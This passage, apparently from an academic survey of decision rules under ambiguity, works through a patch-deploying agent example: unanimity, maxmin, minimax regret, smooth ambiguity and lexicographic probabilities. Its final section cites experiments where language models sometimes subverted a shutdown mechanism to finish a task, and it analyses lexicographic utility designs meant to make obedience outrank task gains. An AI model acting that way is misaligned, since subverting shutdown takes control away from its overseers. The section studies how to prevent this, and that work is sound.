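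Bewley suggested that people keep to the status quo unless an alternative is unanimously better. If the patch agent's status quo is to hold off, it will ask, because asking is the only unanimously better option. Applying the patch and running the trial both have negative expected utility at p = 0.4. But if the system installs patches automatically unless the agent intervenes, applying is the status quo, and the agent will let it go ahead because nothing is unanimously better. The agent acts differently on the same evidence and utilities because someone chose a different default.

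Levi instead applied a second criterion, security, to the acts that are E-admissible. If the agent measures security by the lowest expected utility over the interval, it should ask, because the lowest value is 0.8 for asking and −2 for the alternative. Maxmin expected utility applies this worst-case test to every available act, not only the E-admissible ones. Steele (2007), in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, finds a two-stage rule of this kind very plausible, but argues that its departure from expected utility theory goes beyond failing to rank every option.

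The patch example shows one such departure. Suppose a contract pays 20 if the patch is incompatible and costs 10 if it is compatible, and a coin toss gives the agent an even chance of getting the contract instead of the act it chose. Applying now then has an expected utility of 0 if the patch is compatible and 5 if it is not, while asking has −2.5 and 9. The lowest expected utility over the interval is 1 for applying and −0.2 for asking, so the security test favours applying. Giving both acts the same chance of being replaced has reversed the choice, which independence forbids. The unanimity rule never does this, because the replacement only halves the difference between the acts at every p.

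The agent could also let a person decide. In the patch example, asking is already one of the acts, and its utility accounts for the delay. A designer could tell the agent to ask whenever asking is among several permitted acts. But the gap does not by itself justify asking. If the utility of asking were 2 units lower in each state, the trial would have higher expected utility at every p in the interval, and neither rule would permit asking.

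### Whether the rules permit too much

Bardier and colleagues describe a trade-off between conviction and decisiveness. Their example is someone comparing young basketball players before the NBA draft, when teams select new players. Bewley's rule ranks one player above another only if he is the better choice in every plausible scenario. It might single out an exceptional player such as Victor Wembanyama in 2023, but rank nobody in a more even year such as 2024.

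Their alternative ranks f above g when both its lowest and its highest expected utilities are higher. This adds no rankings in the patch example, because the range for applying the patch contains the trial's range, which in turn contains the range for asking. The two treatments in the blood-group example have the same range, so the rule ranks them equally, and a tiny improvement to either one would settle the choice. The rule is more decisive here than Bewley's, but it does not account for which treatment does better under each probability.

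Defenders of gaps can reply that the permissions have limits. If applying an incompatible patch did 23 units of damage instead of 10, asking would beat applying even at p = 0.8, so applying would no longer be permissible. The permissions also narrow as data arrive. If two thirds of patches continue to be compatible, then after 27 cases the interval runs from 18/29 to 20/29, or about 0.62 to 0.69. The whole interval is above 8/13, so applying is the only permissible act. Defenders would say that treating two acts as permissible accurately reflects the evidence of an agent that has seen only three cases.

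Leaving options unranked works well when more evidence is coming. It helps less when the ranking is incomplete because values conflict, which more cases may never resolve, or when the agent has to choose now. Someone must then supply a rule for picking an option, and the status quo rule shows that the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of a prior.

### Hare's two boxes

Other critics think the unanimity rule leaves too little unranked. Their main example comes from *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010). An agent has no ranking between two prizes, A and B, and adding a dollar to either does not create one. Someone tosses a coin to decide which prize goes in which of two opaque boxes, then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. The agent sees where the dollar goes but not where the prizes are.

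| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | A + $1 | B + $1 |
| Left box | B | A |

For every utility function u in the agent's set, the right box has an expected utility of ½u(A + $1) + ½u(B + $1), and the left box has ½u(A) + ½u(B). The right box is better under every function, so the unanimity rule requires the agent to take it. But if the agent could look inside the boxes, it would have no preference between them, whichever way the coin had landed.

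Bales and colleagues conclude that the agent may take either box. They defend a principle called Competitiveness, which permits an act if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, reaches the same conclusion using the example of a donor who must drive east or west to deliver money to one of two charities. One charity feeds homeless people and the other runs an arts programme, but the donor has forgotten which is where. Going east would also let the donor give a traveller a lift. Schoenfield argues that expected value matters only as a guide to actual value, so a theory should not require the donor to go east when the donor is certain that the result will be no better than going west.

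Hare gave two arguments for taking the dollar. One is that the dollar is a reason to take the right box and the agent knows of no reason to take the left. Bales and colleagues reply that reasons can't always be considered separately for each good. In their variation, A is a voucher for formal clothes and B is a voucher for casual clothes, and if the coin lands heads, each box also contains a suit. The agent very strongly prefers B with a suit to anything involving A, and only the left box can contain that combination. The agent should therefore take the left box, even though both boxes offer the same chances of A, B and a suit, and only the right box has a dollar. This shows that the value of a good can depend on what comes with it. In Hare's original case, though, the dollar is worth having whichever prize comes with it.

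Hare's other argument compares the two boxes with a single box that contains A or B, which the agent can take with or without a dollar. The agent should obviously take the dollar. Since the chances of each outcome are the same with two boxes, Hare infers that the agent should take the dollar there too. Bales and colleagues answer that the cases differ because, with one box, the dollar makes the outcome better in every state. They also change the odds, so that a die roll puts A in the right box with probability 1/6 and B there otherwise. The agent must still take the dollar when there is one box, but Hare's theory permits taking either of the two boxes, because a utility function that strongly favours A ranks the left box higher. A defender of Hare can reply that the two boxes now offer different chances of each prize, so the agent has something to weigh against the dollar.

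Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, identifies the principles in conflict by imagining a third box, which has the same prizes as the right box but no dollar. The agent should be indifferent between this box and the left one, since they offer the same prizes with the same chances. It should prefer the right box to the third, which is a dollar worse either way, so it should also prefer the right box to the left. Anyone who accepts gaps but denies this conclusion must reject one of these steps, and Doody reports that they usually reject the indifference. By contrast, *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) recommends comparing options by their chances of good outcomes even when some outcomes are not comparable.

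*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) gives a newer argument for the indifference. Start with a gamble that yields an apple, an orange and poison, in that order, in three equally likely states. Swapping the apple and the poison gives poison, orange, apple. Swapping the orange and the poison then gives orange, poison, apple, and swapping the apple and the poison again gives orange, apple, poison. Each step exchanges a fruit with poison between two equally likely states, and the two are comparable because the fruit is better than poison in every respect. The agent should therefore be indifferent at each step, and so between the first gamble and the last. Both yield poison in the third state, so the sure-thing principle lets us ignore that state. The agent should then be indifferent between a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and an orange on tails,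 and one that gives the reverse.

They also reject the appeal to what a fully informed agent would prefer. Someone can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. She knows that with full information she would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but this doesn't give her a reason to bet.

Three gambles with equally likely states show what each side must accept:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
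| G1 | A + $10 | B | A |
| G2 | A | A + $10 | B |
| G3 | B | A | A + $10 |

Suppose even $11 does not settle the choice between A and B. Bales and colleagues suggest a stronger version of their principle, which requires an agent to choose one act over another if the first is worse in no state and the second is worse in at least one. Francis and Gustafsson show that preferring gambles this way leads to a cycle: G1 beats G2 because of state 1, G2 beats G3 because of state 2, and G3 beats G1 because of state 3. Competitiveness alone does not produce this cycle, but Francis and Gustafsson think the reasons for Competitiveness also support the stronger principle.

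However, if we add $1 to every outcome of G2, the unanimity rule now requires the agent to choose G2 over G1, even though it will be $9 worse off in state 1 and no better off in the other two. *Parity, prospects, and predominance* objects to Hare's theory because it can require an option that is no better and might be worse.

A weaker principle avoids the dispute over the boxes. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, call it Negative Dominance. Under this principle, one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. It permits a preference for the right box, since A with a dollar is better than A. But an example from Francis and Gustafsson shows that the unanimity rule can violate even this principle. A worker can have $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, or an even chance of $100,000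 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. Suppose she cannot say whether a day off is worth $1,000 or $4,000 to her. At $4,000, the package with 55 days is better than the sure one, and at $1,000, the package with 5 days is, so she cannot rank the sure package against either. Yet the sure package offers $10,000 and five days more than the gamble does on average, so it is better than the gamble at every rate. Preferring it seems sensible, which is a reason to give up Negative Dominance.

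Tarsney and colleagues use Negative Dominance to argue against gaps in value. Let a and b be two lives that cannot be ranked, and let a+ be a slight improvement on a. In the first lottery, a coin flip determines which of two people gets a and which gets b. In the second, both get a+ on heads and b on tails. Each person has better prospects in the second lottery, but none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first. Anyone who believes in gaps must therefore deny either Negative Dominance or the claim that an option is better if it improves everyone's prospects. Tarsney and colleagues think it most natural to deny Negative Dominance, but doing so undermines the case for leaving the dollar behind, because Competitiveness is a stronger principle of the same kind.

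The patch agent can avoid the dispute because it has only one utility function. Suppose the prizes are two tickets, one that wins if the patch is compatible and one that wins if it is not. The agent cannot rank them, because p may be above or below one half. If a coin toss decides which ticket goes in which box, each box has a one-half chance of holding the winning ticket, whatever p is. One ticket will win, so neither Competitiveness nor Schoenfield's principle permits the agent to leave the dollar. The two boxes are therefore a problem for the unanimity rule when the agent's values conflict, but not when it is only unsure of the probabilities.

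## The case for guarding against the worst probability

An agent can keep its whole range of probabilities and still rank every pair of acts by comparing their lowest expected utilities. This rule is called *maxmin expected utility*, and the usual argument for it begins with a puzzle about an urn.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asks the reader to imagine an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and there are four possible bets on its colour:

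| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg asked people to choose between I and II, and then between III and IV. Very often they preferred I to II and IV to III.

No single probability function fits both choices. For someone who prefers $100 to nothing, choosing I over II means that P(red) > P(black). Choosing IV over III means that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red). The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow, and within each pair that payment is the same.

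Some of the people Ellsberg asked, including the economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him, broke them and stood by their choices after thinking again. The questions were hypothetical and Ellsberg gave no counts, so the answers are poor evidence of how common such violations are. But they show that people who understand the axioms can still break them after careful reflection. In a similar test with two urns, letting people first draw a small sample made little difference, which suggests that three past cases might not remove the patch agent's ambiguity either.

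A credal set can explain the pattern. The probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for bet I, 0 for II, 1/3 for III and 2/3 for IV. Someone who compares these lowest chances will choose I over II and IV over III. The unanimity rule leaves both pairs unranked, because black may be more or less likely than red. Steele points out that indeterminate belief makes the common choices permissible but does not explain why anyone would definitely prefer them.

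Ellsberg's own explanation was less extreme than maxmin. He thought many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, without expecting the worst.

### Replacing independence

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived the maxmin rule from axioms. They kept the standard axioms that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that an act at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. But they replaced the independence axiom with two other conditions.

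*Certainty-independence* applies only to mixtures with a sure outcome. If the agent prefers f to g, it must still do so when each has the same chance of being replaced by the same fixed payoff. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the patch agent receives the result of its act or a sure 2. The lowest expected utility of applying the patch rises from −2 to 0, and that of asking rises from 0.8 to 1.4, so asking still ranks higher. An uncertain replacement can change the order by offsetting the risk in one act more than in the other, as the contract that paid out on an incompatible patch did for applying.

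*Uncertainty aversion* is the condition that if an agent is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of winning a bet on black could be as low as 0, and so could the chance of winning a bet on yellow. Tossing a fair coin to choose between these bets gives a 1/3 chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. Ellsberg saw that people could use a coin this way, and in his two-urn questions he did not let them choose both the colour and the urn.

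Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability functions such that

f is at least as good as g if and only if min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] ≥ min over P in C of E_P[u(g)].

The set C is unique unless the agent is indifferent to everything.

The proof plots acts as points and uses separating lines, as the proof of the complete class theorem does. Under uncertainty aversion, the acts at least as good as a given act form a convex region, so a straight line can touch the region at that act without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives a probability. Every such line has the same slope for an expected utility maximiser, but the slope can vary from act to act for an agent averse to ambiguity. These probabilities make up the set C. Certainty-independence ensures that no probability in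 C gives an act an expected utility below the value the agent puts on it, so that value is the act's lowest expected utility over C.

Gilboa and Schmeidler note that their result also supports Wald's *minimax* criterion in statistics, which minimises the largest expected loss. Here C contains the distributions the statistician thinks possible.

### Worst outcome or worst regret

Savage suggested a different way to guard against the worst, now called *minimax regret*. An act's regret at a given probability is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best available act's. The agent chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest. For the patch agent, with p between 0.4 and 0.8, the two rules disagree:

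| Act | Lowest expected utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | −2.0 | 2.8 |
| Trial | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Hold off | 0 | 6.0 |

Under maxmin, the agent should ask. Under minimax regret, it should choose the trial if it isn't allowed to randomise. If it is, it should apply the patch with probability 6/13 and ask otherwise, which cuts the largest regret to about 1.3.

An act's regret depends on which other acts are available. If the agent could not apply the patch, the largest regret from the trial would still be 1.6, but the largest regret from asking would drop to 0.8. An agent that cannot randomise would therefore switch from the trial to asking because it had lost an option it was not going to take. Maxmin never does this, because each act's lowest expected utility is the same whatever the alternatives. But minimax regret respects independence, which maxmin violates.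 If every act has the same chance of being replaced by the same thing, all the regrets shrink by the same proportion, so their order does not change.

In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) uses a similar contrast to distinguish ambiguity aversion from *robustness*. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers acts whose value depends less on the unknown probabilities. An agent that seeks robustness wants a choice that gives due weight to every reasonable probability, without arbitrarily favouring one. Nehring argues that robustness is the rational response to ambiguity.

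His main example is a version of Pascal's wager with many rival gods. If one of the gods exists, following the right faith is worth 9, following a wrong one −11 and living a secular life −10. If none exists, any faith is worth −1 and a secular life 0. Each faith looks tempting by itself because it offers a possible gain of 19 over a secular life for a possible loss of 1. But the chooser has no reason to favour one faith over another, so picking one is no better than drawing lots. If there are m faiths and one of the gods exists, drawing lots is worth −11 + 20/m on average. With more than 20 faiths this is below −10, so a secular life is better than drawing lots whether or not a god exists.

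This argument works only because the rival faiths are available. If a government banned all but one, the chooser could no longer object that picking it was arbitrary. Nehring concludes that robustness is a property of choosing an act from a particular set of alternatives, not of the act itself. He therefore accepts that removing an unchosen option can change what the agent should do. If one denies this and gives up independence instead, his other axioms lead to a form of maxmin, which he calls only "semi-rational".

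Nehring's own rule scores each act at each extreme probability in the credal set, from 0 for the worst undominated act to 1 for the best. The agent then chooses the act whose lowest score is highest. When the patch agent can randomise, only applying, asking and mixtures of the two are undominated. Asking scores 1 at p = 0.4 and 0 at p = 0.8, and applying scores the reverse, so the agent should toss a fair coin to choose between them.

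Nehring's rule recommends a coin toss between any two incomparable acts, however unequal the possible losses, which is an odd way to decide whether to change a live computer system. Nehring replies that an agent that finds the stakes decisive can rank the acts, and he also expects his rule to prove too simple. Still, the rule draws attention to the upper end of the probability interval, which maxmin ignores in the patch example. All four acts there do at least as well with a compatible patch as with an incompatible one, so the maxmin agent evaluates them all at p = 0.4 and behaves exactly like a Bayesian who is sure of that number.

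### Completing an incomplete ranking

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) gives the same person two preference rankings, one that follows the unanimity rule and one that follows maxmin. Theorists often present these rules as rivals. The unanimity rule keeps independence and gives up completeness, and maxmin does the reverse. In the paper, a preference is *objectively* rational if its holder can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively* rational if others cannot convince its holder that it is wrong. The objective ranking follows the unanimity rule and may have gaps, but the subjective ranking is complete because the person eventually has to choose.

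They assume that the first ranking satisfies independence and the other axioms of the unanimity rule, including completeness for sure outcomes. The second satisfies the maxmin axioms other than uncertainty aversion. Two conditions connect them:

- *Consistency*: if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- *Caution*: if an uncertain act g is not objectively at least as good as a sure outcome f, then f is subjectively at least as good as g.

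By the theorem, these assumptions hold exactly when a single credal set and a single utility function produce both rankings, the first by unanimity and the second by maxmin. Uncertainty aversion then follows from Caution.

The patch example shows why. Asking has an expected utility between 0.8 and 3.6. It beats a sure 0.7 at every probability, so by Consistency the agent must find asking at least as good as 0.7. At some probabilities it does not beat a sure 0.9, so by Caution the agent must find 0.9 at least as good as asking. The same reasoning applies to every number below or above 0.8, so the value of asking is 0.8. By the same method, the value of applying is −2. The agent now prefers asking to applying, although it could not have justified that preference to someone who believed p was 0.8.

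An agent can therefore accept the case for gaps in its justified preferences and still follow maxmin when it acts. But the theorem does not show that it should. Gilboa and colleagues regard Consistency as essential to their interpretation and describe Caution as far more demanding. If the second ranking must satisfy independence instead of Caution, the agent ends up with one probability from its set. A Bayesian who uses p = 0.6 has also completed the ranking given by the interval from 0.4 to 0.8. The Bayesian and the maxmin agent then disagree about how to fill the gaps, but they may agree on everything the evidence supports.

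Maxmin choices also do not show which incomplete ranking they complete. Miyashita and Nakamura (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, study an agent that ranks f above g only if the lowest expected utility of f is at least as high as the highest of g. This rule leaves more pairs unranked than the unanimity rule does, and may not rank a bet against the same bet plus a penny. Maxmin can complete this ranking too.

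### Milder rules

An agent can also give some weight to the best case. Under the *α-maxmin* rule, the value of an act is α times its lowest expected utility plus 1 − α times its highest. Bardier and colleagues report that Mira Frick and co-authors derived this rule as another way to complete the unanimity ranking. Bardier and colleagues obtain it by completing their own ranking, which compares acts by their worst and best cases. The patch agent applies the patch if α is below 6/13 and asks if α is above it. Because every act improves as p rises, choosing α in this example amounts to choosing a single probability between 0.4 and 0.8.

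Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the *smooth ambiguity model* in 2005. It does not pick out the extreme probabilities at all. The agent gives each probability p in its set a weight μ(p), and the value of an act is

V(f) = Σ μ(p) · φ(E_p[u(f)]),

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the agent simply averages the probabilities, as a Bayesian would. If φ curves downwards, a fall in expected utility counts for more than an equal rise, so the agent dislikes acts whose expected utility varies a lot with p.

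Suppose the patch agent gives a weight of 0.4 to p = 0.4 and 0.6 to p = 0.8, and that φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where a larger a means more aversion to ambiguity. The table gives the sure utility that the agent finds exactly as good as each act:

| Aversion to ambiguity | Apply | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| None (φ is a straight line) | 2.80 | 2.48 |
| a = 0.1 | 2.01 | 2.38 |
| a = 1 | −1.08 | 1.63 |
| As a grows without limit | −2.00 | 0.80 |

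An agent with no aversion to ambiguity applies the patch, and a moderately averse one asks. Maxmin is the limiting case as aversion increases. The smooth model also avoids a sharp cutoff between probabilities that count and those that don't, since an implausible one can have a small weight. But the agent needs those weights, and it used a credal set because it could not get them from three cases. The model suits an agent that can weigh its hypotheses but does not want to rely entirely on the average.

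### Pessimism and the edge of the set

Critics often call maxmin pessimistic, or even paranoid. Nehring thinks this misdescribes the agent's beliefs. An agent that evaluates applying the patch at p = 0.4 still has the whole interval as its belief, not just p = 0.4. He thinks critics should instead target how the agent behaves.

We can calculate the loss from caution in the patch example. Suppose two thirds of patches continue to be compatible and the agent learns how each one turns out, whatever it does. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would start applying patches after six cases. The maxmin agent would keep asking until it had seen more than 24, losing about 0.67 per patch compared with applying. But if the first three cases were misleading and only 40 per cent of patches were compatible, asking would save 2.8 per patch. Caution looks worthwhile if there is a serious possibility of being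 misled in this way, but maxmin takes no account of how likely that is.

The choice also depends on where the credal set ends. With two successes in three cases, the lower end of Walley's interval is 2/(3 + s), where s is the number of unseen extra observations. The maxmin agent applies the patch if s is below 1/4, asks if it is between 1/4 and 4, and holds off if it is above 4. Walley suggests values from 1 to 2, and the agent asks at all of them, so the choice here is fairly stable. In other cases, one extra probability at the edge of the set could determine the choice, however little the evidence supported it.

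Gilboa and colleagues reply that what counts as hard evidence is partly a matter of judgment, like the choice of significance level in a statistical test. They add that the set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem comes from the agent's preferences and need not contain every probability that the evidence allows. This makes the rule less extreme but the set harder to interpret. Nehring cites work by Marciano Siniscalchi showing that a maxmin agent can often make the same choices as an α-maxmin agent with a larger set. For instance, maxmin with probabilities from 0.5 to 0.7 gives every act in a two-state problem the same value as α-maxmin with probabilities from 0.4 to 0.8 and α = 3/4. An observer cannot tell from these choices whether the agent is less uncertain or less cautious.

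Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made a broader attack in 2009. According to Nehring, they argued that theories of ambiguity aversion had failed to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational, and stressed that such theories have trouble with choices made over time. Suppose, for example, that a maxmin agent facing Ellsberg's urn prefers bet IV, which wins on black or yellow, to bet III, which wins on red or yellow. It will learn whether the ball is yellow before it has to commit itself. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, and the agent updates every probability in its set, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. The agent now prefers to bet on red, so it wants to switch to bet III. It knew from the start that it would want to switch if the ball was not yellow, yet it still preferred bet IV then. New evidence can also widen a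 credal set, an effect called dilation.

Nehring agrees that the literature has not shown that maxmin choices are rational responses to ambiguity. A representation theorem redescribes a pattern of choices, which might instead come from a dislike of certain sources of risk. This matters less for a program whose designer has supplied both the credal set and the rule, because the designer knows where the choices come from. Nehring is less persuaded by the problem of choices over time. He suggests that if aversion to ambiguity is rational, the difficulties may be real, and agents and theorists may have to get used to them. He also points out that the unanimity rule avoids them, because an agent that never ranked III against IV has no earlier preference to reverse.

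## The case for strict priority among hypotheses and goals

The patch agent has so far assumed that its record of past cases is accurate. It may want to ignore the possibility of a faulty record in ordinary comparisons, but still use that possibility to choose between acts that are otherwise equal, and to know what to do if the record turns out to be faulty. An agent with one ordinary probability function cannot do all of this, but an agent that ranks its hypotheses in strict order of priority can. It can rank its goals in a similar way.

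### What one probability function cannot do

Suppose the agent's logs are accurate (state a), delayed (b) or altered (c), and it must choose between three acts:

| Act | a: accurate | b: delayed | c: altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| z | 4.99 | 1000 | 1000 |

Act z is like x with insurance. It costs 0.01 if the logs are accurate and pays 1000 if they are not.

If the agent gives b and c a probability of zero, it is indifferent between x and y. It is even indifferent between x and an act worth 5, −1 and −1, which x dominates. It also cannot work out what to believe if it discovers that the logs are inaccurate, because the usual formula for a conditional probability then divides zero by zero. Events like this are *Savage-null*, meaning that what happens in them doesn't affect the agent's preferences.

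A positive probability solves these problems but creates another. If b and c together have probability ε, z is better than x whenever 1000ε is greater than 0.01(1 − ε), which is true once ε exceeds about one in 100,000. Whatever positive ε the agent chooses, someone could offer a prize large enough to make it give up the 0.01.

Game theorists have the same difficulty. In *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption*, Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi (2016) describe a player, Ann, who wants to be certain that her opponent Bob is rational and also to give each of his possible actions positive probability. If a rational Bob would never take some of those actions, Ann cannot do both with ordinary probabilities.

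### Several distributions in order

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, solve the problem by giving the agent a list of probability distributions, p₁ to p_K, called a *lexicographic probability system*. The agent first compares acts by their expected utilities under p₁. If they tie, it compares them under p₂, and so on, in the way that a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then by their second. In symbols,

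f is at least as good as g if and only if (E₁[u(f)], …, E_K[u(f)]) ≥_L (E₁[u(g)], …, E_K[u(g)]),

where E_k is the expected value under p_k and ≥_L is the dictionary order.

They derive this formula from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms, but apply the Archimedean axiom only to acts that differ in a single state. Preferences are still complete and transitive, satisfy independence, and rank outcomes the same way in every state that matters to the agent. What happens in one state can therefore matter infinitely more than what happens in another, though no outcome can matter infinitely more than another within the same state. The agent never needs more probability distributions than there are states.

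Let p₁ give a probability of 1 to accurate logs, and let p₂ give 0.7 to delayed logs and 0.3 to altered ones:

| Act | Expected utility under p₁ | Expected utility under p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 0 |
| y | 5 | 0.4 |
| z | 4.99 | 1000 |

The agent prefers y to x because y wins the tie-break. It ranks z last, and would do so even if the prize were a billion.

The agent also knows what to do if it learns that the logs are not accurate. It discards p₁, which gave that event no probability, and uses p₂, so z becomes the best act and x the worst. If it learns only that the logs are not delayed, it keeps p₁ and conditions p₂ on the remaining states, which puts all of p₂'s probability on c. Acts x and y still tie under p₁, but x now wins the tie-break, 0 to −1.

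This works whatever the agent learns only if every state has positive probability somewhere in the list. Blume and colleagues ensure this by requiring the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state, which leaves no Savage-null events. The agent then never prefers an act to one that dominates it, and has conditional probabilities for every nonempty event.

Their example of how this departs from expected utility is a die that might land on an edge. The agent gives each face a probability of 1/6 under p₁ and each of the twelve edges a probability of 1/12 under p₂. One bet pays v dollars if the die shows a one. The other pays a dollar if it shows a two or lands on any edge. The agent prefers the first bet if v is more than 1, and otherwise prefers the second. It is never indifferent between them, whereas an agent that maximised ordinary expected utility would be indifferent at some value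 of v.

Only the first distribution is unique. In the log example, p₂ could give the three states probabilities of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 without changing any preference, because the agent consults p₂ only when acts tie in state a. Blume and colleagues also show that a single probability function can represent the same preferences if it can use infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. The three states would have probabilities 1 − ε, 0.7ε and 0.3ε, with ε infinitesimal. Act y then beats x by 0.4ε, and 1000ε is too small to make up for the 0.01 lost by choosing z.

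This agent has the same utility function at every level. *Generalized Subjective Lexicographic Expected Utility Representation* (Cruz Sanchez, 2016) allows infinitely many levels and a different attitude to risk at each, so an agent could become more cautious when facing an unlikely catastrophe.

Strong evidence that the logs are accurate is not nearly enough to justify strict priority. The lexicographic agent would refuse the insurance in z no matter how large the payout, which seems reckless if faults sometimes happen.

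The lower levels are also hard to justify from evidence. An agent with the same p₁ but with the 0.7 and 0.3 swapped would agree with the first agent whenever p₁ ranks one option above the other, but would prefer x to y. Bach and Perea ý Monsuwé, in *Agreeing to disagree with lexicographic prior beliefs*, give an example of two agents whose prior beliefs are almost identical but whose posterior beliefs are completely opposed.

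### Defining "infinitely more likely"

Blume and colleagues define "infinitely more likely" in terms of preferences rather than probabilities. Let S and T be events that cannot both happen. S is infinitely more likely than T if, whenever the agent strictly prefers act f to act g given S, it also prefers f to g given that either S or T has happened, whatever f and g yield in T.

In the example, accurate logs are infinitely more likely than faulty ones. If the logs are accurate, x is better than z by 0.01, so the agent prefers x whatever prize z offers if the logs are faulty. Delayed logs are not infinitely more likely than altered ones, so a larger prize for altered logs can outweigh a smaller one for delayed logs. For example, one act is worth 1 if the logs are delayed and 0 otherwise, and another is worth 3 if they are altered and 0 otherwise. The first is better given delayed logs, but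 given that the logs are either delayed or altered, the second has the higher expected utility, 0.9 against 0.7.

An event can be infinitely less likely than another without being Savage-null. If T is Savage-null, an agent that is indifferent between two acts given S remains indifferent when outcomes in T are also considered. In the log example, the agent is indifferent between x and y given accurate logs but prefers y overall, so T is not Savage-null. Some belief operators, which define when an event counts as settled, rely on the distinction between the two.

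### Hypotheses that overlap

The relation behaves oddly when a state has positive probability at more than one level. Blume and colleagues give the example of a coin that can land on heads, tails or its edge. Heads and tails each have probability 1/2 under p₁, and heads and the edge each have probability 1/2 under p₂. Heads and tails are then each infinitely more likely than the edge, but "heads or tails" is not. Consider the act (2, 0, 0), which has utility 2 on heads, 0 on tails and 0 on the edge. It ties with (1, 1, 0) under p₁ and wins under p₂, 1 to 0.5. If the second act becomes (1, 1, 2), the two still tie under p₁, but the second now wins under p₂, 1.5 to 1. The utility on the edge has reversed a preference that held given heads or tails.

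This cannot happen if each state has positive probability at only one level, as in the log example. The list is then called a *lexicographic conditional probability system*. It is unique, and each distribution after the first gives the agent's beliefs after learning that no state from the earlier levels is true. To characterise this special case, Blume and colleagues assume that the states divide into groups, each infinitely more likely than the next, and that the Archimedean axiom holds within each group.

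Dekel and colleagues complain that this axiom has "a flavor of reverse-engineering", since it requires only that the distributions do not overlap and has no independent appeal. *Lexicographic probabilities and robustness* (Petri, 2020) replaces it with the condition that whenever an agent prefers one act to another, the two acts differ in some state where small changes to their payoffs would not affect the preference. Petri proves that a lexicographic probability system satisfies this condition exactly when its distributions do not overlap.

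The coin example shows how overlap violates it. The agent prefers (2, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), and the two acts differ on both heads and tails. If the 2 falls slightly, or the second act's payoff on tails rises slightly, the acts no longer tie under p₁ and the preference reverses. The preference for y over x in the log example is more stable. If y's payoff for delayed logs fell from 1 to 0.9, y would still be preferred in the tie-break, by 0.33.

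Petri's axiom is easier to judge because it describes behaviour directly, but it still rules out beliefs that seem reasonable. Dekel and colleagues imagine someone who is confident that a coin is fair but has a second hypothesis that it favours heads. These hypotheses overlap, since heads is possible under both. The patch agent's hypotheses would also overlap if its main one were that 60 per cent of patches are compatible and its fallback were that 40 per cent are. One could remove the overlap in the coin example by splitting heads into two states, one for an honest toss and one for a dishonest toss. However, Blume and colleagues point out that if nobody can tell these states apart, nobody can bet on one against the other, so we cannot infer their probabilities from the agent's preferences. It seems better to treat non-overlapping hypotheses as a convenient special case than as a requirement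 of rationality.

### Priority among goals

A *lexicographic utility* ranks goals in the same way. The agent has a list of utility functions and consults a later one only when acts tie on all the earlier ones. Benavoli and colleagues propose this for an AI system that must obey shutdown instructions and otherwise do useful work. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

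In their model, an act specifies whether the system shuts down and what it does about its task. They want the system never to block a shutdown it has been told to carry out or cause one it has been told not to. They also want its preferences about shutting down to be independent of its preferences about the task. If there are finitely many task options, this independence implies that an act's utility is the sum of one term for shutting down or staying on and another for the task.

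Benavoli and colleagues prove that the system can meet all three requirements only if the first term depends on the instruction. Obeying must earn a bonus γ, whether the instruction is to shut down or to stay on, and γ must be larger than anything the system could gain on its task by disobeying. A system may fail to learn this from examples of people's preferences. If the examples leave out the instruction, it will learn to favour whichever option people preferred more often, shutting down or staying on. They therefore suggest building the bonus in and learning only the utility of the task.

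But a system may have many tasks, and their utilities add up. Suppose the patch agent earns a bonus of 100 for obeying and 10 for each compatible patch it installs. The bonus is large enough if nine compatible patches are waiting, but not if there are eleven:

| Instruction and act | Bonus of 100 | Infinite bonus | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to shut down: obeys | 100 | ∞ | (1, 0) |
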